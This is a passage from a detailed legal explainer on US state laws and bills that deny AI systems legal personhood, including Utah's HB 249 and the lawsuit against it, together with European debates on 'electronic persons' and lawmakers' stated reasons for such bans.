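# Laws that bar AI systems from marriage, contracts, authorship, invention, testimony and legal personhood

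## What is a legal person, and what is the legal position of AI systems today?

A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties under the law. Human beings and companies are legal persons. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are not, either in the United States or in any other country whose courts or lawmakers are known to have ruled on the question, and a growing body of law excludes them. Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and four states have enacted one, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that opposes the bills. Older laws also exclude AI systems, though their drafters did not have AI in mind. For example, only a human being can be the inventor on a US patent or sit on the board of a Delaware corporation.

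### Who counts as a person

The threshold is low. A single right or a single duty will do. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, gives the example of pets in Utah, which count much like persons under the state's pet-trust statute for one purpose only, so that money an owner sets aside for an animal's care really goes on its care. (Davis writes for the Nonhuman Rights Project, or NhRP, a US group that litigates on behalf of animals.)

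Lawyers call a human being a natural person. Other legal persons are called "juridical", "juristic" or "fictional" persons, and the standard example is the corporation. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, gives more unusual examples, including temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. The idea that something other than a human being can be a legal person is medieval. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, follow the tradition that credits it to Pope Innocent IV. His 1250 commentary on church law explained that a monastery could have rights, although it had no soul, because it was a *persona ficta*, a person that people had made.

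Natural persons and corporations get their rights from different sources. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that the law creates corporations but only recognises human beings, who would exist anyway. A legislature can dissolve what it has created, and a judge can look past a company to the people behind it when they have used it for fraud. Human rights law forbids states to treat a human being's basic rights that way. The difference matters for proposals to "give AI rights", because rights modelled on a corporation's would depend on what is useful to everyone else, while rights modelled on a human being's would depend on what the AI system deserves. AI Frontiers criticises the more recent US bills for confusing the two.

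Consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. A corporation is a legal person although it feels nothing. Dogs presumably feel a good deal, but legislatures protect them by putting duties on people, not by making dogs legal persons. Hoel and Aguirre argue that an AI system would need a unified, lasting consciousness to deserve the rights of a natural person, but they do not make that a condition for corporate personhood. The sponsors of some recent bills have declared that AI systems are not conscious, but this does not settle whether AI systems could be legal persons in the way corporations are.

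Humans have not always counted as legal persons. Roman law treated slaves as property, and in the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that husband and wife were one person, the husband. The lawyer Katherine Forrest says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that the definition of a person in American legal history "has had a very flexible meaning over time".

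### Rights come in bundles

A corporation can own a building, lease it out and sue the tenant, but it cannot marry or vote. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that it is "convenient" to treat a corporation as a person for contracts and property, and that "we do that because it advances social goals". Legislatures and courts have given corporations only the rights that served those goals.

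Rights also differ in kind. Hoel and Aguirre divide them into powers, such as voting or holding property, and protections, such as the right not to be tortured. A legislature could in principle grant an AI system one kind without the other. It could let the system hold a bank account but still allow its owner to delete the system, or it could forbid cruelty to the system without letting it own anything.

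Natural persons do not all have the same bundle of rights and duties either. A newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it. Lawyers use "legal capacity" to mean either the capacity to hold rights and duties or the capacity to exercise them by one's own acts. A newborn has the first from birth but gains most of the second later, and a guardian acts for the child until then. Legal personhood concerns the capacity to hold rights and duties, which an AI system lacks even if it can negotiate the sale of a house.

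Some writers propose a new bundle of rights and duties for AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sketches a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" with rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts, and duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. The bundle doesn't include marriage or the vote. Alexander and colleagues distrust mixing the status of person and object. They point out that the law once treated slaves as persons for some purposes and objects for others, which led to incoherent law and ultimately war. That is a fair warning against making one being half person and half object, but a weaker objection to a bundle that resembles a company's, since legislatures have granted limited bundles of that kind for centuries.

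Scholars also disagree about what exactly becomes the person. Chesterman treats the New Zealand river as a truly non-human case. Alexander and colleagues answer that the river remains an object, and that the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning it. New Zealand's parliament declared the river itself a person in 2017, but it also appointed human guardians to act in the river's name, and without them the river could do nothing in court. On Alexander and colleagues' view, a company set up around an AI system would be a legal person, but the AI system would still be a thing.

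### Having rights, being liable and acting for someone else

Arguments about AI personhood often treat having rights, being liable and acting for someone else as the same thing, but one can easily exist without the others. Liability is the obligation to pay or be punished for a harm or a broken promise. A baby has rights but is hardly ever liable for anything. An employee who orders paper for an office acts for the employer, so the employer owes the price and owns the paper.

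Acting for someone else does not require personhood. In Rome, a slave had no legal personality but could trade in the market using a fund, the *peculium*, provided by his master. Software is in a comparable position today. Chesterman notes that US electronic-commerce statutes validate deals made by electronic agents (programs that act without a human reviewing each step) without making those programs persons. If the program errs, its user bears the consequences, much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen. Lawyers call this attribution, meaning that what the system does counts as the act of a particular human or company.

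In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers led by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on who is liable when AI causes harm. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concluded that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and so can neither owe duties nor incur liability. Employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit, which is called vicarious liability. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system cannot commit a legal wrong. The injured party has to find a person who was at fault, such as an employee who used the system carelessly (the employer may then be vicariously liable), or bring the case under one of the few rules that do not require fault.

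Making the AI system liable would not necessarily help the victim. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, and the victim would get nothing if the car had no assets.

### What judges can decide and what a statute can close

In the United States, England and most countries that inherited English law, rules come from two main sources. Legislatures pass statutes, and judges build up the common law case by case as they decide disputes that no statute answers. Much of contract law and the law of accidents developed this way. Lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones. A statute overrides the common law where the two conflict, and only a constitution ranks above both.

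A question can therefore stay open until a court or a legislature decides it. NhRP asked New York's courts to recognise a right to liberty in Happy, an elephant. It lost, but two judges on the state's highest court dissented. According to Davis, a Utah bill's author then cited the progress of that case as one reason for legislating. Under the resulting statute, in Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence, animals, plants, land, bodies of water or the weather.

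The Utah chapter's definition of a governmental entity includes "a court", so a judge would have to reject a claim that an AI system is a legal person even if the judge found the case for it entirely convincing. The definition also includes the legislature, but this has less effect because a later legislature can repeal the chapter by an ordinary vote.

Opponents' remaining option is a constitutional challenge. NhRP sued in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had dictated legal conclusions to the courts and so violated the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake that a lawsuit requires, and had raised a political question, which belongs to the elected branches. NhRP challenged the ban as a limit on judges and did not ask the court to decide whether any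 animal or AI system has rights.

Judges also interpret statutes, which is different from making common law. When a court decides whether "individual" in the Patent Act can cover a machine, it is working out what Congress meant, and Congress can change the answer by amending the Act.

### Where AI systems stand now

Under current US law, AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own. AI Frontiers treats this as settled, and Alexander and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 after reviewing accident law, copyright and AI safety legislation. In each field, courts and lawmakers treated AI as an object and traced responsibility to a maker, an owner or a user. The law is much less clear about what kind of object AI is. Froomkin told SAN that in some states there is real confusion over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and that the liability rules for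 the two are "really different". The personhood bans do not settle which of the two a chatbot is.

Most of the new bans, then, confirm the current legal position. A proposal by Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel would "confirm" that AI cannot be a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). It would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The main effect of such laws is to prevent future judges from deciding otherwise.

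England and Wales are in the same position as the United States, but on different authority. No statute there bans AI personhood. The position rests on the taskforce's statement, which does not bind any court but carries weight. English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency, according to *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), an announcement by Fountain Court, the chambers of one of the co-authors.

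The evidence is thinner elsewhere. Alexander and colleagues say that AI systems are objects "everywhere that laws have ruled on the matter", but that the matter is still open in many jurisdictions. Chesterman calls two apparent exceptions from 2017 publicity stunts: Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, and Tokyo gave a chatbot "residency". That year the European Parliament also urged the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one.

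Chesterman nevertheless concludes that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personality, though none has to and all should refrain for now. He also expects that if one state did so, others would probably recognise that status. A state that bans AI personhood might then have to deal with an AI system that became a legal person elsewhere.

### A general rule, or a rule for one role

Utah's statute sets a general rule that AI is not a person in any context. Most laws that exclude AI systems instead specify who may fill one role, usually with a word such as "person", "individual" or "author", and someone later has to decide whether that word covers a machine. Often an agency official decides this when handling an application, and a court then reviews the decision. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin combine the two methods, with a general declaration followed by a list of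 roles. The table gives the main US examples.

| Role | Who made the rule | What the rule turns on | Can a corporation fill the role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a copyrighted work | Copyright Office, then federal courts | "Author" in the Copyright Act | Yes, for work its employees do in their jobs |
| Inventor on a patent | Patent Office, then federal courts | "Individual" in the Patent Act | No |
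| Witness in a federal court | Congress and the federal judiciary, through the rules of evidence | "Person", and the duty to take an oath | No, humans testify about its affairs |
| Director of a Delaware corporation | Delaware's legislature | "Natural person" in the corporation statute | No |
| Spouse | State legislatures and courts | Marriage laws written for two people; some new bills name AI | No |
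| Party to a contract | Courts, with state legislatures for electronic deals | Only a person can owe or be owed performance | Yes |

The last column matters for the argument over bans because a corporation is a legal person and still cannot be an inventor, a director in Delaware or a spouse. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons on the corporate model, they would still be barred from those roles until someone changed the rule for each. Fear of AI spouses is therefore a reason for a rule about marriage, which AI Frontiers recommends instead of a general ban.

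A general ban on AI personhood can also fail to prevent what worries people, because an AI system may not need to be a person to do it. AI Frontiers points out that the enacted bans do not address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation, which is already a legal person. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a company that an AI agent would run by itself. A ban worded like Utah's would not obviously stop such a company.

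## Which legislatures have said that AI cannot be a legal person?

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws that exclude AI from legal personhood. Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills that have not become law, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that criticizes the bills as premature. Only Idaho and Utah directly prohibit granting personhood to AI systems. North Dakota and Tennessee changed their statutory definitions of "person", which leaves judges slightly more discretion.

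| State and bill | Kind of text | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | List of excluded things | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Definition of "person" | Passed both chambers | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah HB 249 | List of excluded things | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee SB 837 (House companion HB 849) | Definition of "person" | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | In force since April 2026 |
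| Oklahoma HB 3546 | List of excluded things | House 94–2 | Stalled after the House vote |
| Ohio HB 469 | Long bill with duties and liability rules | – | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri SB 1012 and others | Long bill; another copies Utah's list | – | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | General declaration and list of roles | – | Not enacted |
| Washington, South Carolina | Utah's list | – | Not enacted |

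### How the four laws passed

Idaho's legislature was the first to say that AI cannot be a legal person. In February 2022 Representative Tammy Nichols, a Republican, introduced a bill denying personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Read literally, this covered human beings, who are animals, and arguably corporations, as inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that Nichols returned within a week with a substitute, HB 720, which put "nonhuman" before "animals" and preserved the status of the companies and towns that Idaho already recognised as legal persons. Governor Brad Little signed it on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

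Nichols mainly wanted to stop the campaign to win legal rights for animals, rivers and forests. AI Frontiers calls AI "almost an afterthought" in the early bills. Florida had already passed a narrower law in 2020, which stops local governments from granting rights to plants, animals or bodies of water but does not mention AI.

North Dakota's bill was originally the broadest of all. The 2023 draft would have barred anyone from granting personhood, "or any right personhood entails", to AI, animals, the environment, corporations or governmental entities. Taken literally, it would have prevented a North Dakota company from owning its own office. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" instead. *Laws Shifting Circles* (Leshem, 2026) describes the result as a statute that "expressly narrows" who counts as a person. Liebman does not class it with the Idaho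 and Utah laws, because it only defines how to interpret a word in the state's code. The two descriptions are compatible, and they explain why some writers count one more ban than others do.

In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks introduced HB 249 in January 2024 after a constituent suggested the idea. The Senate passed it without debate, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it in March. The law lists eleven things that cannot be legal persons, compared with four in Idaho's law, including artificial intelligence, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

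Voting in both states split largely along party lines. By Liebman's count, Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the two bills. Later votes suggest wider support. Tennessee's House voted 93–2 and Oklahoma's voted 94–2. Republicans hold about three quarters of the House seats in Tennessee and four fifths in Oklahoma, so most of the Democrats must have voted in favor. Tennessee's Senate was an exception, with a 26–6 vote close to its party split. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that bills introduced since 2025 have increasingly dealt with AI alone. Legislators can more easily vote against personhood for AI than for a river.

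Tennessee's bill took the longest to become law. Its sponsors filed it in February 2025, and it stayed in a House subcommittee for a year. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Tennessee House Bill 849* (2025), the House took it up on 8 April 2026, and the Senate version became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. Some articles published in 2026, including The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, are out of date because they still list Tennessee among the states with pending bills.

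### The bills that have not become law

Oklahoma came closest when its House passed HB 3546 in March 2026, but the bill then stalled. Ohio's HB 469 had not moved past the House Technology and Innovation Committee by April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*).

One Missouri bill copied Utah's list. In another, SB 1012, a Senate committee combined an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" with disclosure rules for AI-generated political advertising and new crimes of producing deepfakes. Bundling can help a bill, since few politicians want to vote against a deepfake law, but it also gives opponents more to object to. Neither approach had produced a law when the 2026 session ended.

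Washington's bill was prompted by a vote in the city of Everett, which gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, State Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against granting legal status to non-human things. The Regulatory Review says he presented it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Abell took his list of non-human things from Utah, and that list included AI. South Carolina's bill has the same eleven categories and definitions.

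All five of these legislatures, and Wisconsin's, start a new term in January 2027, and bills that have not passed do not carry over. Ohio's bill can still pass until the end of December 2026. Anyone who wants to revive one of the others has to file it again, possibly with different wording.

### Lists, definitions and longer codes

Idaho's statute consists of one prohibition, that the listed things "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", followed by the sentence protecting companies. It does not define personhood or specify who must not grant it. It sits in a chapter about who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, which offers a clue to its meaning.

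Utah's drafters filled both gaps by addressing the prohibition to governmental entities and defining legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" or those of "a person other than an individual". Without the second half of that definition, a court could have refused an AI system the status of a human being but granted it the status of a company. Utah Code also defines "land" and "body of water" for the prohibition, but not "artificial intelligence", so a judge would have to decide what the term covers.

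Utah's law omits Idaho's sentence protecting corporations, and Brooks would not tell a reporter whether corporate personhood should survive. Corporations almost certainly remain legal persons in Utah, because they are not on the law's list of things denied personhood, and the phrase "a person other than an individual" makes sense only if such persons exist.

Tennessee instead changed its definition of "person", which in the state's statutes no longer covers AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware "or any type of machine". If a Tennessee statute allows "a person" to apply for a licence or bring a claim, an AI system cannot do so. But the definition applies only to statutes, and only where the context does not require otherwise. A Tennessee judge could therefore, in theory, recognise an AI system as a person under the common law, which a Utah judge could not do. In practice, few judges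 would do so just after the legislature had excluded AI from the definition used across the state's statutes.

As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* contained four definitions, later reduced to one. "Human being" meant a living member of the human species, "including the unborn human being during the entire embryonic and fetal stages". "Life" meant the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, and "natural person" meant a living member of the species, with no mention of the unborn. All but the definition of "human being" expressly excluded AI and machines. The draft would have changed the meaning of "human being" throughout the state's statutes, though it did not explicitly say that an embryo is a person.

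It is slightly uncertain which of the bill's four definitions became law. FastDemocracy reproduces a summary of the enacted law that mentions only "person", but Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, lists all four terms and gives the effective date as 23 April 2026. Orrick's list matches the bill as introduced, and the House committees recommended the bill only if it was amended. Most likely, legislators dropped the other three definitions before enactment and Orrick's tracker follows the older text.

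The link with abortion extends beyond Tennessee. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Idaho and Utah also have statutes suggesting that embryos are people. It argues that these statutes and the bans on AI personhood rest on the same idea, that human genetics make a person. That idea would explain why the laws include embryos and exclude AI, but the article points out that it cannot explain why corporations are legal persons.

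The Ohio and Missouri bills are longer because they cover more subjects. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would add twelve sections to the state's code. One declares AI systems nonsentient and denies them "any form of legal personhood". Others bar them from marrying, holding company office or owning property, or assign liability for harm they cause. The rest would impose duties on private companies, which Idaho's and Utah's laws do not. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare or property, and owners or developers would have to notify the authorities promptly after a serious accident.

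Missouri's bill is clearly related to Ohio's. Under both, a company could not escape liability merely by labelling its system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked", and the three phrases appear in the same order. Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* also takes its definition of a government entity almost word for word from Utah. Combining the two texts introduced a drafting error. Ohio's bill provides that no AI system shall receive personhood "nor be considered to possess consciousness". Missouri's bill uses Utah's subject instead, so "no government entity" shall grant personhood to an AI system, "nor be considered to possess consciousness". Read literally, the second half means that Missouri's courts and legislature shall not be considered conscious.

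Missouri improved on Ohio's definition of AI by narrowing it. Ohio's covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving", which would include a chess program. Under Missouri's, the system must also make inferences or decisions autonomously and materially influence decisions affecting people, property or legal rights. The narrower definition makes little difference to the ban on personhood, since nobody proposes personhood for software like a chess program, but it matters a good deal to companies because they have to document how they supervise every system covered.

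None of these texts has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review recommends a sunset clause, under which a ban would lapse after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. It also suggests an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed. Its claim that the existing laws close the question "permanently" is too strong, because any later legislature can repeal them. But opponents of a ban would need to find a sponsor, a majority and a reason for legislators to spend time on repeal. A sunset clause would shift that burden to the ban's supporters.

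### What a ban does in practice

Utah's HB 249 does not require companies that build or use AI in the state to change anything. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. Nobody can be fined under the law, and no agency is responsible for enforcing it.

Utah's ban binds judges, but it will rarely change how they decide a case. If someone had sued in Salt Lake City before 2024 in the name of an AI system, asking the court to stop the developer from deleting it, a judge would very probably have dismissed the case. The ban changes the result only if a judge would otherwise have let the AI sue, and so far there is no sign that any judge would.

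Utah's law also restricts city councils and state agencies. This matters in practice because the law blocks local measures like Everett's vote to recognize a river's rights. A Utah city could not create a registry of AI persons, and a state board could not treat an AI system as a person in its rules.

A state ban does not control federal law. If Congress or the federal courts changed the rules on who can be an inventor or an author, the new rules would apply despite Idaho's and Utah's statutes.

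### The lawsuit against Utah's ban

On 29 January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) and Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer, asked a state trial court to strike down all of HB 249 under four clauses of Utah's constitution. AI was a side issue for the NhRP, which works for animals, but a ruling against the statute would also have removed the ban on legal personhood for AI.

Two of the claims concerned the powers of judges. The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* that developing the common law is a core function of the courts, and that the legislature had taken over that function by dictating the outcome of every future case about personhood. The plaintiffs relied on *Vega v. Jordan Valley Medical Center*, a 2019 decision of Utah's Supreme Court. A lower court had dismissed a widow's malpractice suit over her husband's death because she had not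 first obtained a certificate from a state agency. The Supreme Court held the certificate requirement unconstitutional because it let an agency make final decisions in cases that belonged to judges. NhRP argued that the 2024 legislature had likewise decided cases that belonged to judges, before anyone had filed them.

The Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* replied that legislatures routinely override the common law. It too cited a 2019 Supreme Court decision, under which the legislature "is empowered to recalibrate and even reverse" the courts' common-law rulings. The state has the better argument. In *Vega* an agency was judging the merits of one woman's case, whereas HB 249 is a general rule, which legislatures exist to make and which judges still apply to the cases before them. NhRP's complaint accepts that the legislature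 may "create, define, and modernize the law". The plaintiffs had to show that a rule covering every non-human thing and every possible right is different in kind, and they cited no decision that made that distinction.

A third claim was that HB 249 unlawfully bound future legislatures. Utah's constitution forbids laws "granting irrevocably any franchise, privilege or immunity", and HB 249 lists the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood. Here the complaint turned to AI, arguing that lawmakers should not take the question "off the proverbial table" when artificial general intelligence might be only decades away. The state answered, correctly it seems, that nothing in HB 249 prevents a later legislature from amending or repealing it. The constitutional clause also fits the claim poorly, because HB 249 grants nobody a privilege.

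NhRP's fourth and most concrete claim was that HB 249 had made Utah's pet trusts unenforceable. It argued that a pet entitled to money left in trust for it is a legal person, and that HB 249 forbids courts to recognise it as one. Utah's constitution guarantees a legal remedy for injuries, and the legislature had provided no substitute. The state replied that the guarantee protects people, not animals.

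The statute's wording is ambiguous in a way that matters for pet trusts and would matter for AI as well. "The legal rights and obligations of an individual" could mean the whole set or any one of them. If it means the whole set, a court could let an AI system hold money for a limited purpose without granting it "legal personhood". If it means any one of them, as NhRP concluded, the statute forbids granting even a single right. NhRP's reading matches the usual legal definition of a person, but it oddly implies that Utah's legislature abolished pet trusts by accident. A judge who wanted to avoid that result could choose the first reading, or hold that a pet benefits from a trust without having rights in it.

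The two sides also disputed whether the case belonged in court. NhRP had suffered no injury of its own, so it relied on public-interest standing, a Utah doctrine that let a suitable party raise an issue of great public importance. The state objected that someone with a pet trust would be a better plaintiff and that there had been "no public outcry" against HB 249. In the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025), the plaintiffs answered that since 2006 Utah's courts had required only an appropriate party, not the most appropriate one, and that every member of the public who commented at the bill's House committee hearing had opposed it.

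The state also argued that animal rights are a political question, which judges have no legal standards for answering. It cited a 2021 case about whether judges may rule on petitions to change a person's legal sex, but the Nonhuman Rights Project pointed out that Utah's Supreme Court had rejected the political-question argument in that case.

Meanwhile, the legislature had abolished public-interest standing in a law that took effect on 7 May 2025. The state asked the judge to take the law into account, and NhRP replied that it could not apply to a suit already under way. The court dismissed the case on 8 May. Liebman reports that it did so because the case was not justiciable, meaning that the dispute was not one for a court to decide. The judge did not rule on whether HB 249 is constitutional. The Regulatory Review described the case as pending in 2026, which could be correct only if the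 plaintiffs had appealed.

The next challenger will probably need a dispute in which the ban harms them. The state gave the example of a relative who contests a will that leaves money to a pet. A similar case for AI might involve heirs who contest a will that leaves money directly to a companion chatbot.

### Would a federal law override the bans?

Congress can override state laws on subjects within its powers, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that limit, restrict or otherwise regulate AI systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to draft a federal statute that would override many of them. The order could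 not repeal any state law by itself.

Pre-emption of this kind would probably not affect the laws in Idaho and Utah. A moratorium on regulating AI stops a state from enforcing rules against the people who build or use AI, and these two statutes contain no such rules. They govern how the state's own institutions answer a question of state law. Tennessee's and North Dakota's definitions are even harder to describe as regulation. If refusing to let an AI system own property counted as AI regulation because it restricts what people can do with the system, a large part of ordinary property and company law would count too.

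The long bills in Ohio and Missouri are more vulnerable to pre-emption because they would require companies to supervise their systems, carry out risk assessments and report accidents, which are the kinds of duties that supporters of pre-emption object to. A court might strike out those duties and keep the clause on personhood. Congress could also expressly ban AI personhood nationally or forbid states to ban it, but neither the 2025 moratorium nor Trump's order did so.

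### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament considered giving some robots legal personhood five years before Idaho acted. On 16 February 2017 it passed a resolution on robots and civil law by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to examine several ways of compensating people whom robots injure. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, "in the long run", the legal status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

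The proposal was meant to get victims compensated. Members of the Parliament worried that a robot that learned from experience might do something its maker could not have foreseen, leaving nobody at fault. If the robot itself were liable and had money or insurance, the victim would not have to prove who had made the mistake. The resolution was only a request and gave robots no rights.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, and that one modelled on companies would not work because companies are directed by people. Critics also suspected that manufacturers would use the robot's legal status to avoid liability. A group of experts appointed by the European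 Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2019. They argued that almost any harm from an autonomous system can be traced to a risk taken by an existing person or company, and that where it cannot, it is better to make new rules for existing persons and companies than to create a new kind of legal person. They added that an electronic person would need its own assets before it could compensate anyone. This is the strongest objection, because whoever supplied those assets could pay the victim directly.

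The Parliament later came to share that view, and in October 2020 it proposed a regulation on AI liability whose preamble described AI systems as having "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The Commission did not take up that text, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 has no clause on legal personality. The Act places its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, takes the same approach.

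European lawmakers may also have less need for a ban. In most continental legal systems, legislatures, not judges, create new kinds of legal person, so an AI system remains a thing unless a parliament decides otherwise. Colombia shares this legal tradition, but in 2016 its Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights without any statute making it one.

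## What reasons do lawmakers give, and do they hold up?

Sponsors of personhood bans have given five main reasons. They want to stop companies from blaming their software, reserve rights for human beings, block legal rights for rivers and animals, protect people who grow attached to chatbots, and prevent AI from gaining power over people. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin also declare that AI systems are not conscious, a claim that needs its own justification.

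### Stopping companies from blaming the software

Representative Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican sponsor of Ohio's HB 469, told a reporter he wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Ohio Capital Journal, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's HB 3546, said in a press release that the bill would stop people using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026).

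It is reasonable to worry that companies could use AI systems with legal personality to limit their liability, as they already do with subsidiaries. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, an opinion article for The Epoch Times, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) imagine chains of AI-owned shell companies that leave victims with nobody worth suing. A court can hold a company's owners liable, but *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that courts seldom do.

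However, AI systems are not currently legal persons, so a company that says "the AI did it" is arguing that nobody at the company was at fault. The four enacted bans don't prevent that argument. California addressed it with a law that forbids defendants in civil cases to argue that the AI acted autonomously. The law helps victims whether or not AI can be a legal person.

Victims also need proof of who was responsible, and a ban on personhood does not produce the records that could provide it. John Crisp, founder of the Ohio company FalconForge AI, testified in favour of HB 469 but also asked for mandatory audit trails "showing which human made which decision, at what time", according to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025).

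Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that HB 469's liability rules would close "a dangerous loophole". TechNet, a trade association whose members include several leading AI companies, called the rules "an existential risk" for developers. Ohio could enact or reject them without deciding anything about personhood.

### Keeping rights for human beings

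Claggett bases his bill on the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that human beings are made in the image of God. Senator Mark Pody, who sponsored Tennessee's law, said in the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* that he wanted to separate AI from "God-created life". Tammy Nichols of Idaho told Sital Kalantry, the law professor who wrote *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms".

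These beliefs are a reason not to give an AI system the rights of a human being, but a much weaker reason to deny it the rights of a company. Someone can believe that human rights come from God and still register a company, because a company's rights come from the legislature. In 2022, Idaho Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols how the state could recognise corporations as persons but no other non-human thing. According to Liebman, Nichols answered only that her bill would not interfere with corporations. In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy denied that corporations have personhood at all, but every state recognises them as legal persons.

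Terjesen and Ryall make a secular version of the argument. They start from Aristotle's distinction between imagination, which humans share with other animals, and *nous*, the ability to grasp abstract concepts such as justice. A child who understands fairness can apply it to a situation that no definition covers. They argue that an AI system only produces text that resembles how people have talked about fairness. It therefore cannot deliberate about what is right or bear moral responsibility, which they call "the only coherent basis for legal personhood".

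Requiring *nous* for legal personhood would exclude newborn babies, who cannot deliberate either but are legal persons everywhere. It would also exclude corporations. Terjesen and Ryall have a better answer here, which is that every corporation has directors and officers whom a court can question and punish. This does distinguish corporations from an AI system acting alone, but it has nothing to do with *nous*, and a legislature could respond by requiring a responsible human behind every AI person.

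Their claim about what AI can understand is also weak. It rests on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's proof that observational data alone cannot establish cause and effect, but an AI agent that changes a program, runs it and sees what happens is doing more than observing.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, which supports the human-only view, predicts that some jurisdictions will eventually recognise AI rights. It argues that free-speech defences in US litigation already imply "something very close to AI personhood". These defences need not imply that, since a company can claim free speech for itself or its users.

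### Stopping legal rights for rivers and animals

Nichols told an Idaho Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that rights for farm animals would disrupt its business. When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking such rights, she said no and called her bill "proactive". In Utah, Walt Brooks complained that "attorneys and environmentalists" were "arming themselves" with personhood. His examples were Happy the elephant, a river in Brazil and dairy cows.

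If a river can sue, whoever speaks for it can go to court to stop a dam or a housing development, and a state legislature may reasonably want to decide who has that power. Voters may disagree with the legislature's decision. Liebman cites a Utah State University survey in which 60 percent of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake.

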